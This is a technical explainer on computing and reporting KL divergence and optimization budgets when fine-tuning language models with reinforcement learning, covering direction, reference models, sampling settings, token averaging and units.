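# Reporting KL Divergence and Optimization Budgets in Language Model Fine-Tuning

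## What a KL budget is and why reported figures disagree

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers who fine-tune language models use it to report how far training has moved a model from its starting point. Many of them treat it as a budget, meaning the amount of change a training method is allowed to make, or has made, to achieve a higher score. Authors calculate and report KL divergence in different ways, so two authors can give very different figures for the same pair of models.

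### Language models, rewards and the reference policy

The core property of a language model is that it assigns probabilities to text, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models. The model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces a response by picking one, appending it and repeating the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it, so the model also defines a distribution over complete responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own actions, a language model seen in this way is called a policy.

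Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. RL from human feedback bases this training on people's judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four responses to the same prompt and asked them to pick the best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. They then generated responses with the policy (the model being fine-tuned), scored them with the reward model, and used an RL algorithm to make high-scoring responses more probable. Some newer work replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, which suits mathematics and code.

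The reference policy is the fixed model from which developers measure the trained policy's distance. It is usually a copy of the model taken just before the RL stage.

### KL divergence and the nat

Write π for the trained policy, ρ for the reference policy, x for a prompt and y for a response. For one prompt, the divergence is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where the sum runs over every possible response y. To get the same quantity by sampling, draw many responses from the trained policy, divide each one's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference, take the logarithm, and average. A figure for a whole model is then an average over prompts as well.

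Suppose the reference policy has only two possible responses, "yes" and "no", each with probability 0.5, and training shifts these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. Real policies have far too many possible responses to compute this sum. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 24-token continuation could take about 10¹¹³ forms. Laboratories therefore estimate the divergence from samples, using formulas that differ in their errors.

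KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A response with a log-ratio of one nat is e times, or about 2.72 times, as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. A divergence of one nat means that the geometric mean of this ratio over the trained policy's own responses is e. Adding nats multiplies the ratios, so ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. In *Q&A 2*, Lambert uses data compression to explain why the divergence is never negative, treating it as the extra length needed to encode one distribution's output with a code built for another. One nat per response is 1.443 extra bits per response.

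Lambert also accepts a viewer's correction there that KL divergence is not a mathematical distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the result. People who train models still use "KL distance" as shorthand.

### Expected reward minus β times KL

The usual training objective puts the reward and the divergence into one expression, which the developer tries to make as large as possible:

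E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here r is the reward and E is its average over the training prompts and the policy's responses. The penalty coefficient β, a positive number, is how much reward the policy must gain to offset each extra nat of KL divergence. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought this form of control to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They rewarded a network for well-formed melodies and molecules and penalized its divergence from a fixed copy trained on data. Three years later, Ziegler and colleagues used the method to fine-tune pretrained language models on human preferences.

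The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. As β decreases, the policy goes from nearly matching the reference to concentrating probability on the responses with the highest reward. In the two-response case, a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" with β at about 0.455 gives the shift to 0.9 and 0.1.

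The KL penalty gives up some reward to keep the policy close to the original model, because a high reward can be misleading. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained their reward model on a limited range of text, and a policy that produces text outside that range can get high scores that mean little. If training keeps optimizing such a score, the quality it is meant to measure eventually falls, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In the 2019 work, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty should limit the loss of skills from earlier training.

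### Three meanings of "budget"

The word "budget" has at least three uses in this literature, and some papers switch between them.

A KL budget can be a ceiling set in advance, though papers define that ceiling differently. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) maximize expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ ρ) being at most ε. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) allows a divergence of mδ for a response of m + 1 tokens, so the ceiling grows with length. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets a ceiling B and shows that, for small changes, this limits the size of the change in log-probabilities to an amount proportional to the square root of B.

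"Budget" can also mean the strength of the KL penalty, β. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models at seven values of β, "representing different KL budgets". Direct alignment algorithms learn from preference data without a separate reward model, but they keep β. At the same settings, a model with 1 billion parameters reached much higher KL values than the larger models. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same model size and β sometimes ended at quite different divergences when only the random seed differed. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to bring the measured divergence to a target, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text.

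Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that maximizing reward under a KL ceiling and maximizing it with a KL penalty are mathematically equivalent problems, so varying β gives the best achievable reward at every ceiling. But the ceiling that matches a given β depends on the reward, the reference policy and the prompts. If both rewards in the two-response case are doubled and β stays at 0.455, the best policy's probability of "yes" rises to 98.8 percent and its divergence rises from 0.37 to 0.63 nats. The equivalence also applies only to the exact optimum, which training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after 2 million sampled continuations. *ARES* (2025), on training models to reason over text and images, describes its KL loss as equivalent to enforcing a budget. That description fits best when a controller adjusts the penalty according to a running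 estimate of the divergence, as in the paper's derivation, because a fixed β does not respond to the divergence.

In the third use, a KL budget is the distance from the starting model, measured after training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compare training methods at equal divergence from the starting model and describe that divergence as "an optimization budget consumed by the algorithm". Gao and colleagues also describe KL as a resource to be spent. In nearly all their RL experiments they set the KL penalty to zero, so the divergence in those experiments was neither penalized in the objective nor capped.

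Training without a KL penalty has become more common. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty toward a reference policy. The lecture also shows a public training log for a 7-billion-parameter model in which β is zero but the software still records the divergence, which rises and then fluctuates. Reporting β as the KL budget for this run would not show that the policy moved.

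"A KL budget of 10 nats" is ambiguous however KL is measured. It could mean that the developer allowed up to 10 nats, in which case the policy might have stopped at 4, or that the policy's final KL was 10 nats. If the reported number is a β, it can't be compared with either figure.

### One result, four printed figures

Suppose everyone agrees to report the KL divergence measured after training. A hypothetical policy diverges from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token, over responses of exactly 200 tokens. Each of the following is a correct way to report that result.

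| Printed figure | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nats per token | the average itself |
| 10 | nats per response | 0.05 × 200 |
| 14.4 | bits per response | 10 × 1.443 |
| 3.16 | square root of the nats per response | √10 |

The largest of these numbers is almost 290 times the smallest. A reader who sees 14.4 in one paper and 10 in another may conclude that the first policy moved 44 percent further, when both numbers describe the same policy. Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of the square root of the KL divergence, but elsewhere in the same paper they give divergences in nats.

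Equal KL figures can also mislead. The cheerful-text policy of Ziegler and colleagues had the same 10-nat target as the invented policy, but its continuations were only 24 tokens long. That is about 0.42 nats per token, more than eight times the invented policy's 0.05. Whether the two policies have moved equally far depends on whether KL is compared per response or per token.

Readers can convert between all of these figures if the author states the unit, the length and whether the figure is a square root. Conversion is easier here because every response is 200 tokens long. When responses vary in length, there are several ways to average over tokens, and they give different results.

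Other differences cannot be corrected by arithmetic. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured" in *2.3 measurand*, an entry in its international vocabulary of measurement. Nats and bits are two units for the same measurand, but switching from KL(π ‖ ρ) to KL(ρ ‖ π) changes the measurand, because the average then runs over the reference policy's responses. In the two-response case, the shift to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 measures 0.37 nats in the first direction and 0.51 in the second. For the policy that says "yes" 98.8 percent of the time, the figures are 0.63 and 1.52. No constant factor converts one direction to the other. With two responses and a known reference, one could still calculate the missing figure from the reported one, but with 10¹¹³ responses a single average is not enough to determine it.

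Both directions of KL divergence are in use. Gao and colleagues average over the trained policy's outputs. Lambert's lecture cites a finding that the forgetting of old skills closely follows KL divergence, but that finding uses an average over the original model's outputs. A developer therefore cannot use a divergence measured the first way to predict forgetting from that finding.

The choice of prompts has the same effect. A policy trained to summarize news might sit 10 nats from its reference on news articles and 1 nat on arithmetic questions. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the average would be 5.5 nats. A reader given only that average would need both models and the news prompts to measure the 10 nats again.

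## Defining what is measured: direction, reference model, prompts and sampling

A KL figure depends on the two models being compared and on the prompts and responses included in the average. If two figures differ in any of these, drawing more samples will not make them agree.

### Reverse and forward KL

Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ ρ), averages over the trained policy's own responses. Forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's. In the two-response case, the shift from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 has a reverse KL of 0.368 nats. The forward calculation is:

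forward KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

Training made "no" five times less probable. Reverse KL gives that change a weight of 0.1, because the trained policy now says "no" only a tenth of the time. Forward KL gives it a weight of 0.5. With the same reference, the gap between the two directions grows as the policy moves away:

| Policy's probability of "yes" | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
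|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| 0.60 | 0.0201 | 0.0204 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 2.761 |

The two directions nearly agree for any small change to a model, as they do at the top of the table. For a small change δ in a model's parameters, Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, approximate the divergence as ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the parameters. Swapping the two models turns δ into −δ, which leaves the expression unchanged, so the two directions differ only in smaller, higher-order terms. In the two-response case, both divergences are close to 2d², where d is the shift away from 0.5.

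For large shifts, the higher-order terms dominate. Reverse KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, in this example, because training can at most double the probability of "yes". Forward KL has no upper limit, and would be infinite for a policy that never made a mistake if the reference sometimes makes one. Reverse KL is larger when training spreads probability out. For example, a policy with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a reverse KL of 0.511 nats and a forward KL of 0.368 nats from a reference with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

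Papers use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. Shah and colleagues and Zhang and Ba call KL(π ‖ ρ) the reverse KL. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same expression the forward KL, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for KL(ρ ‖ π). Descriptions in words can be just as unclear. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write of the KL divergence "between the fine-tuned and base policy", and only their formula shows that they average over the base model's outputs. Authors should therefore print the formula, with the two models in order, and say which model generated the responses.

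For responses of many tokens, direction involves two choices: the order of the models in the token-level formula and which model generates the text. Tang and Munos write the divergence between whole responses as the expected sum of token-level divergences, where the trained policy generates the text before each token. If a program swaps the two models in the token-level formula but still samples text from the trained policy, it does not compute the forward KL of whole responses, which requires text from the reference policy.

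How much the direction matters depends on the use. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several measures of change as predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognize items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at the clothing task. A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 percent for reverse KL and 34 to 58 percent for measures of change in the network's weights. Either direction would therefore have worked as a predictor in that experiment. But their theoretical account of why RL forgets less than supervised training uses reverse KL. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point.

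The difference between forward and reverse KL is larger when a developer uses the divergence as a training objective. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) models old knowledge and a new task as two separate bell curves. For the same gain on the new task, training a single-peaked policy with forward KL lost less of the old knowledge than training it with reverse KL (a drop of 0.64 against 0.70), but reverse KL lost less when the policy had multiple peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also favors reverse KL when old and new behavior barely overlap, because reverse KL updates then disturb the old behavior by only an exponentially small amount.

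### The reference model

The model just before RL is usually a supervised one (*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, 2025), but the reference can also be an earlier RL checkpoint (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A divergence from the pretrained model reflects changes from all later training, including learning to follow instructions and use a chat format. A divergence from the supervised checkpoint reflects only changes from the RL stage, and one from the previous round's model reflects only changes from the latest round.

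Calling the reference "the initial model" leaves its training stage unclear. Shah and colleagues use the initial model as the reference in all their experiments, but one of these models is the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and another is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training. Equal KL figures for those two runs would cover different parts of training. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, names its Stage-1 supervised model as the reference and gives a formula that shows both the direction and the averaging over length.

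Some developers change the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy hardly changes. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that such resets also improved results on a summarization task. At each reset the logged divergence falls to about zero, even though the policy has not moved back toward the original reference.

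Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a reason to expect small KL figures from such runs. They measure the average number of samples a model needs to produce a response with the highest possible reward. In an example they constructed, the starting model needs at most six. Training with a fixed reference makes the best response exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises, and progress then stalls. A strong KL penalty prevents this but holds the policy near its reference, far from the optimum. Resetting the reference lets a developer keep the strong penalty, because the policy can stay close to each reference and still move far in total. The final stage's KL is then a poor measure of the distance from the original model.

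Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's own parameters. After each update, the average becomes η times the old average plus (1 − η) times the current parameters. If every update moves the parameters by the same amount, and the pull of the penalty is small, the average settles at 1/(1 − η) updates behind the policy, or 100 updates at η = 0.99. The divergence from this reference can stay flat for thousands of updates while the policy moves steadily away from where it began.

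Papers also report divergence from the policy that generated the current batch of training data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses this divergence to exclude some responses that the current policy has moved too far from. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), the divergence between the policy in training and the policy generating its data stays around 0.001. A reader who mistook this for divergence from the starting model would conclude that training had barely changed the model.

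### Why successive figures do not add

The KL divergences measured at each stage of training generally do not add up to the divergence from the original model. Suppose one round of training moves the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7, and a second moves it from 0.7 to 0.9. Measured from the model at the start of each round, the reverse KL is 0.082 and then 0.116 nats, which add up to 0.199 when summed before rounding. Measured from the original model, the reverse KL after the second round is 0.368 nats, almost twice as much. If a third round returns the probability to 0.5, it adds 0.511 nats to the sum, but the policy is then identical to the original and its divergence is zero.

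Write π₀, π₁ and π₂ for the original model and the models after one and two rounds. The exact relation is

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + E( log π₁(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) )

with the last average taken over responses from π₂. The first round's own KL uses the same log-ratio but averages it over responses from π₁. In the example, the average over π₂ is 0.252 nats where the first round reported 0.082.

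Under Zhang and Ba's approximation, divergence grows with the square of the parameter change, so adding up the divergences of separate steps can give the wrong total. Ten equal small steps in the same direction produce a total divergence 100 times that of one step, but their separate divergences add up to only 10 times that of one step. When steps go in opposing directions, they cancel, and the sum is too large.

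If the reference changes during training, an author needs to say when and how it changed, and to measure the final policy directly against one named, fixed checkpoint. This requires keeping the checkpoint's weights and using them to score the final policy's responses. Repeated rounds of RLHF can avoid the problem by restarting each round from the base policy, so that a round's divergence from its starting point is also its divergence from the base. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found restarting from the base to be the most robust choice, although it leaves less room for optimization.

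### Which prompts go into the average

The choice of prompts determines what the average KL divergence measures. Training prompts show how much the policy changed on the material it was trained on, including anything it memorized. Held-out prompts from the same source show how much of that change carries over to new problems of the same kind. Unrelated prompts, such as history questions for a model trained on mathematics, show side effects.

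Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting by measuring KL divergence on the new task. Earlier researchers had tied forgetting to the change on past tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a large model has too many past tasks to sample. For a 3-billion-parameter language model, a curve fitted to new-task KL explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and say that the relationship is untested in the largest models. A developer with no data from earlier tasks can therefore use new-task KL as a warning sign, but it does not measure how far the policy moved on other prompts.

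Using the same prompts each time makes it easier to follow a policy through training. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, tracked entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's predictions are, on 64 held-out prompts. They saved one response to each prompt from the starting policy and rescored those responses before every update. Reverse KL needs fresh responses from the current policy at every checkpoint, so only the prompts can stay fixed. If the starting policy is also the reference, log-ratios on its saved responses estimate forward KL instead.

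The description of the prompts should give the dataset and version, the split, the number of prompts and the number of responses to each. If the prompts come from several sources, the author should also give the proportions and a separate KL figure for each source.

### Temperature and truncation

Most software can adjust a language model's probabilities before generating text from them. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 favor the likeliest tokens and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. If each response is a single token, a policy that gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives them 0.988 and 0.012 at T = 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. A reference model that gives each response 0.5 stays the same.

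| Temperature | Sampling and scoring at T (nats) | Sampling at T, scoring at 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.561 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.038 |

The middle column gives three KL divergences, each between a different pair of distributions. At T = 0.5 and T = 2, the right-hand column is not a KL divergence, because the responses come from one distribution and the log-ratios from another. A KL divergence is never negative, but this average becomes negative above a temperature of about 2.2.

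Truncation removes unlikely tokens, which can make the reverse KL infinite. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the reference gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, and the trained policy gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The reverse KL is 0.383 nats. With top-p at 0.95, the reference keeps only the first token, while the policy keeps both. The policy still produces the second token 30 percent of the time, but the reference can never produce it, so the reverse KL is infinite. The forward KL is still finite, at 0.357 nats.

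*Stale but Stable* describes the same failure when the software that generates training data truncates its token distribution and the policy being trained does not. One fix is to restrict the policy to the tokens the generator kept, which makes the divergence finite but changes which distributions are compared. The paper's experiments avoid the problem by setting temperature and top-p to 1 and turning top-k off.

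Even mild truncation adds up over a long response. Wang and colleagues sampled text with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95, and the tokens they kept held, on average, 99 percent of the model's probability at each step. The divergence of a truncated sampler from the untruncated model is minus the logarithm of the kept share, which here averages at least 0.01 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, truncation alone therefore produces a divergence of at least 2 nats.

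Readers often cannot find out which sampling settings were used. Wang and colleagues surveyed 105 technical reports, papers and public recipes for RL with checkable answers, and 50 of them did not disclose how they sampled during training, including most of the reports on large models. Of the 55 that did, 46 used no truncation and a matching temperature. Readers cannot reliably infer the missing settings from software defaults. Most of the 19 training programs in the survey sample at temperature 1 without truncation, but ROLL uses a temperature of 0.95, top-p of 0.7 and top-k of 50, and then scores the text without applying the temperature. The widely used generation program vLLM returns log-probabilities computed before truncation by default, which leads to the mixture in the table's right-hand column.

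The settings used in training also affect the resulting policy. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, ten more training steps lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.7 to 75.3 percent with uncorrected truncation, but raised it to 84.0 percent without truncation. An author should therefore report the settings used for training and those used for measuring the divergence. Measuring at temperature 1 without truncation compares the models' own distributions. Deployment settings can be used to compare what users would see, provided that both models get the same settings in sampling and in scoring. The author should also name the software, since the same weights can give different probabilities in training and generation programs (*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, 2026).

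### Templates, length limits and the tokens that count

Software wraps a chat model's prompt in a template that marks whose turn it is and often includes a system message with general instructions. The template is part of the prompt, so changing it changes every probability that follows. The template matters most when the reference is a pretrained model that was trained on little text in that format, because part of the measured divergence then comes from the trained policy having learned the format. Authors should publish the exact template and say whether both models received it.

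A length limit can lower the divergence per response but cannot raise it, because the total is a sum of expected token-level divergences, none of which is negative. Shah and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens during training. Wang and colleagues allowed 2,048 for their smaller model, and about 30 percent of its responses still reached the limit. The average also depends on whether cut-off responses are included. Suppose a policy diverges by 0.01 nats per token, 70 percent of its responses are 1,000 tokens long, and the rest stop at 2,048. The average is 13.1 nats per response. If the software excludes cut-off responses, as some training programs do when calculating the loss, the average falls to 10 nats.

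The KL calculation should include the end-of-response token. A policy that has learned to write longer responses gives this token a lower probability than the reference model does, and leaving it out hides that change. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that token-level entropies add up to the entropy of whole responses only under the same generation and stopping rules. The same condition applies to KL.

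Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and products may hide it from the user. The full divergence has two parts:

KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(reasoning) + E( KL(answer, given the reasoning) )

Training might change the reasoning by 8 nats and the answer that follows a given piece of reasoning by only 0.5. The KL term in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) covers only the reasoning tokens, so it would correspond to 8 nats here. Scoring only the answer tokens would give 0.5 nats, and scoring both would give 8.5. The divergence between the visible answers alone, over all the reasoning that could have led to them, is a fourth quantity. It is at most 8.5 nats, but calculating it requires more than one piece of reasoning per answer.

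Tool outputs need different treatment because the model does not write them. For a given query, the text a search engine returns has the same probability whichever policy sent the query, so it cancels out of the log-ratio. Software that scores this text as if the model had written it adds log-ratios for words that neither policy generated. The returned text still affects the probabilities of everything the model writes afterwards, so repeating the measurement with a different search index can give a different KL estimate.

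## Choosing the unit: tokens, sequences, nats, bits and square roots

Even when the models, direction, prompts and sampling settings are fixed, a paper can report the divergence per response, per token or per character, in nats or bits, and with or without a square root. Converting between these forms starts from how the divergence of a whole response relates to the divergences of its tokens.

### The chain rule

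Because the probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, including that of the end-of-response token:

log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ) )

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and hₜ is the prompt plus the response so far. Per-sequence KL is the average of the left side over the policy's responses. To average the right side, hold hₜ fixed. The policy then draws yₜ from π(· | hₜ), so the average log-ratio at that position is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier text as well gives the chain rule:

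KL(π ‖ ρ) = E( Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ ρ(· | hₜ) ) )

where E is the average over responses from π. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, also give an equivalent form, in which each next-token divergence has a weight equal to the probability that the policy's response begins with the text before it. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews and estimated its divergence from the starting model at 6.76, a figure for whole responses.

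Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is "yes" or "no". The policy gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5, so the first position contributes 0.368 nats. At the second position, let the next-token divergence be 0.02 nats after "yes" and 0.5 after "no". The per-sequence KL is:

0.368 + 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.436 nats

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 come from the policy's own responses. If a program adds up the same next-token divergences along the reference's responses, both weights become 0.5 and the total is 0.628, which is neither the reverse nor the forward KL. Scoring a fixed set of human-written answers has the same problem.

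The sum doesn't show how evenly the divergence is spread over the tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared next-token distributions before and after RL, along the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that cannot exceed log 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for one trained model and more than 98 percent for another. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the original model's answers was enough to recover the gains from RL.

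If KL were concentrated in the same way, an average of 0.05 nats per token could come from 2.5 nats at 2 percent of positions and no change at the rest, and very few tokens would have a divergence near 0.05.

### Three averages over the same responses

Suppose a policy writes two responses. The next-token divergences add up to 10 nats over the 100 tokens of the first response and 18 nats over the 900 tokens of the second.

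| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sequence mean | (10 + 18) / 2 | 14 nats per response |
| Mean of the per-response averages | (10/100 + 18/900) / 2 | 0.06 nats per token |
| Pooled per-token mean | (10 + 18) / (100 + 900) | 0.028 nats per token |

The per-sequence mean estimates the divergence between distributions over whole responses. The usual training objective and theorems that relate reward to a KL budget use this KL, so it suits questions about how far a policy has moved in total. The pooled mean gives the divergence at a token picked at random from everything the policy wrote, so long responses dominate it. It suits questions about a volume of text, such as how much two programs' probabilities differ per million tokens. The mean of per-response averages gives a ten-word refusal the same weight as a long essay, so it is useful for checking whether the typical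 response has changed a lot relative to its length.

Multiplying the pooled mean by the average length of 500 tokens gives the per-sequence mean (0.028 × 500 = 14 nats). Multiplying the mean of per-response averages by the same length gives 30 nats, more than twice the correct total, because the shorter response has more divergence per token. Readers can therefore calculate the pooled mean from the per-sequence mean and the average length, but they need data on the individual responses to calculate the mean of per-response averages.

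A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large change over a whole response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) considers how similar two responses to the same prompt tend to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows that this similarity can differ between two models by at most √(Lk), where L is the average response length in tokens and k is the average KL per token. If k is 0.01 nats, the limit is 0.5 for 25-token responses. For 100-token responses the limit is 1, which no difference on this scale can exceed anyway.

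Training software does not always make clear which average it logs. Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, TRL, implements Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against one another. Its *grpo_trainer.py* file averages KL over all the tokens on each processor, then averages the results across processors. If one processor handles both responses in the example, the logged value is 0.028. If each response goes to a different processor, it is 0.06. Changing the number of processors can therefore change the logged KL even when the policy and responses stay the same.

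Hugging Face's manual page *GRPO Trainer* describes this value only as "the average KL divergence". Another copy of GRPO code, hosted on Hugging Face, averages within each response first, so on one processor it would log 0.06. For Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL algorithm, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the logged KL as a mean but does not specify what the mean is taken over. The next entry in its list is an entropy measure labelled "token-level", although the formula sums over each response before averaging. Authors who take a KL value from a training log should check the code that produced it.

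### When responses get longer or shorter

Response length often changes during training, and this affects the three averages differently. Suppose the second response in the example grows from 900 to 1,900 tokens.

| Case | Per-sequence mean | Mean of per-response averages | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 14 | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| New tokens diverge by 0.02 nats each | 24 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
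| New tokens do not diverge | 14 | 0.055 | 0.014 |

In the middle row, the per-sequence mean rises by 71 percent, the mean of per-response averages stays the same, and the pooled mean falls by 14 percent. A reader who saw only the pooled mean could conclude that the policy had moved back toward its reference. In the last row, which resembles a policy whose changes are mostly near the start of a response, the pooled mean halves although the total divergence stays at 14 nats.

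The averaging rule in the training loss can also cause such changes in length. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that averages the loss. Responses become concise in one run and rambling in the other. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how this happens when the loss averages within each response first, as in the original GRPO. Each token of a short response then has more weight, so short correct responses are reinforced more strongly, which favors brevity, and short incorrect responses are penalized more strongly, which favors length. Responses therefore tend to shorten when accuracy is high and lengthen when it is low. The paper describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where the two pressures roughly balance, and larger in a variant called GSPO.

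Pooling over tokens has a different problem, which *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) demonstrates: if correct and incorrect responses differ in average length, the longer group gets more weight in the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another rule, which divides every response's total by the same maximum length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, this rule would give 0.014 for the KL example. That is the per-sequence mean divided by 1,000, but a reader could easily mistake it for a pooled mean.

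A KL penalty summed over tokens also affects response length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that, with a fixed β, the summed penalty for a response of L tokens is β × L times the average divergence per token, so it can favor short outputs. Dividing by length removes that effect, but a policy can then lower its penalty by adding tokens on which its distribution is close to the reference model's.

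Two runs that average the loss differently can thus end with different response lengths, and part of the gap in their KL will come from length alone. Plotting the average response length next to the KL helps readers see this effect.

### Nats and bits

One bit is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so bits are a convenient unit for measuring doublings. In the two-response case, training can at most double the probability of "yes", so the maximum reverse KL is one bit.

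Many papers do not name the unit, but readers can infer it from a worked value or from code. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives one divergence as log(64) ≈ 4.2. The base-2 logarithm of 64 is 6, so the paper uses natural logarithms and its KL values are in nats. The TRL file for GRPO converts log-probabilities back to probabilities with powers of e, so its logged KL is also in nats.

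### Different tokenizers

Different model families use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one lab's tokenizer splits a 1,200-character response into 300 tokens and another's splits it into 240. If each lab's policy diverges from its own reference by 12 nats on such responses, the first lab will report 0.04 nats per token and the second 0.05, a 25 percent gap that comes entirely from the tokenizers.

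Dividing by characters gives both laboratories 0.01 nats per character. Dividing by bytes gives the same number for plain English text, where each character takes one byte in UTF-8, the usual encoding. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so 0.03 nats per character in Chinese is about 0.01 nats per byte. An author who compares policies across languages should therefore say whether the divisor is characters or bytes.

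These figures standardize only the divisor. A policy can still lower its KL per character by padding its answers, and the author must choose between pooling all the text and averaging response by response. If the two laboratories used different reference models or prompts, their figures still measure different quantities.

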